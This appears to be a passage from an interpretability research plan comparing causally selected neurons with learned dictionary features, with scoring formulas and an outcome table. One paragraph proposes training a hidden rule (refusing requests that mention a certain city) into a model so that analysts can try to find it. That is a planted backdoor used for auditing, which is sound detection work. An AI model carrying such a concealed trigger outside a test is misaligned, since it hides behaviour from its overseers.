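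One test would score blind descriptions of the units on general text. A language model would describe each unit from ordinary text, without seeing the task. A second model, which doesn't know how the unit was chosen, would use the description to predict which new passages activate it. The passages should cover the unit's whole activation range, since neurons are hardest to describe at lower activations. Korznikov and colleagues' averages over 100 neurons had margins of error of about 0.05, so the difference between two such averages has a margin of about 0.07. Using 1,000 units per combination would reduce that margin to about 0.02.

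One test would have a judge read the unit descriptions and predict how changing each unit will affect the output on a new prompt. As a control, the judge would also make predictions from shuffled descriptions, because it might guess many of the effects from the prompt alone.

To test whether the approach can recover planted mechanisms, the researchers would train a hidden rule into a dense model, such as refusing any request that mentions a certain city, and ask analysts to find it. Only some of the analysts would know which output to examine. Small models in which the units that implement the rule are known could then show whether the analysts selected the right units, as well as whether they can state the rule.

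The claim that causal localisation *substitutes* for a dictionary is a claim about how the two choices interact. Let $s(N,c)$ be the average description score of causally selected neurons and $s(N,m)$ the score of activation-matched ones, with $T$ in place of $N$ for transcoder features. Causal selection narrows the gap between neurons and features by

$$\left[s(T,m) - s(N,m)\right] - \left[s(T,c) - s(N,c)\right].$$

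Suppose activation-matched features score 0.85 and activation-matched neurons 0.65, while causally selected ones score 0.87 and 0.80. The gap falls from 0.20 to 0.07, so causal selection removes about two-thirds of the dictionary's advantage over neurons. If both scores had risen by 0.10 instead, causal selection would be useful with either kind of unit, but it wouldn't replace the dictionary because the gap would still be 0.20.

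The table shows which results for causally selected neurons would support each conclusion. "Match" means an average within 0.05 of the best dictionary, with a margin of error small enough to rule out a larger gap.

| Outcome | Full replacement | Partial replacement | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out faithfulness | Match on new templates | Match only on familiar templates | No better than rotated neurons |
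| Blind descriptions | Match on general text | Gap narrows but remains | No better than activation-matched neurons |
| Unseen interventions | Match | Better than shuffled descriptions, worse than features | No better than shuffled descriptions |
| Planted mechanisms | Match even when analysts don't know the output | Match only when they know it | Analysts rarely find the rule |

Causal localisation could fully replace a learned sparse basis only if the result in the first column held for all four outcomes, across tasks and model families. This standard would be hard to meet because analysts who don't know which output to study would have to rank neurons for many outputs or browse them by activation.

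Partial replacement would require at least the results in the second column. High faithfulness alone wouldn't be enough. If neurons passed on the agreement task but failed on the refusal task, the researchers should report the two tasks separately, since an average wouldn't show where a dictionary is still necessary.
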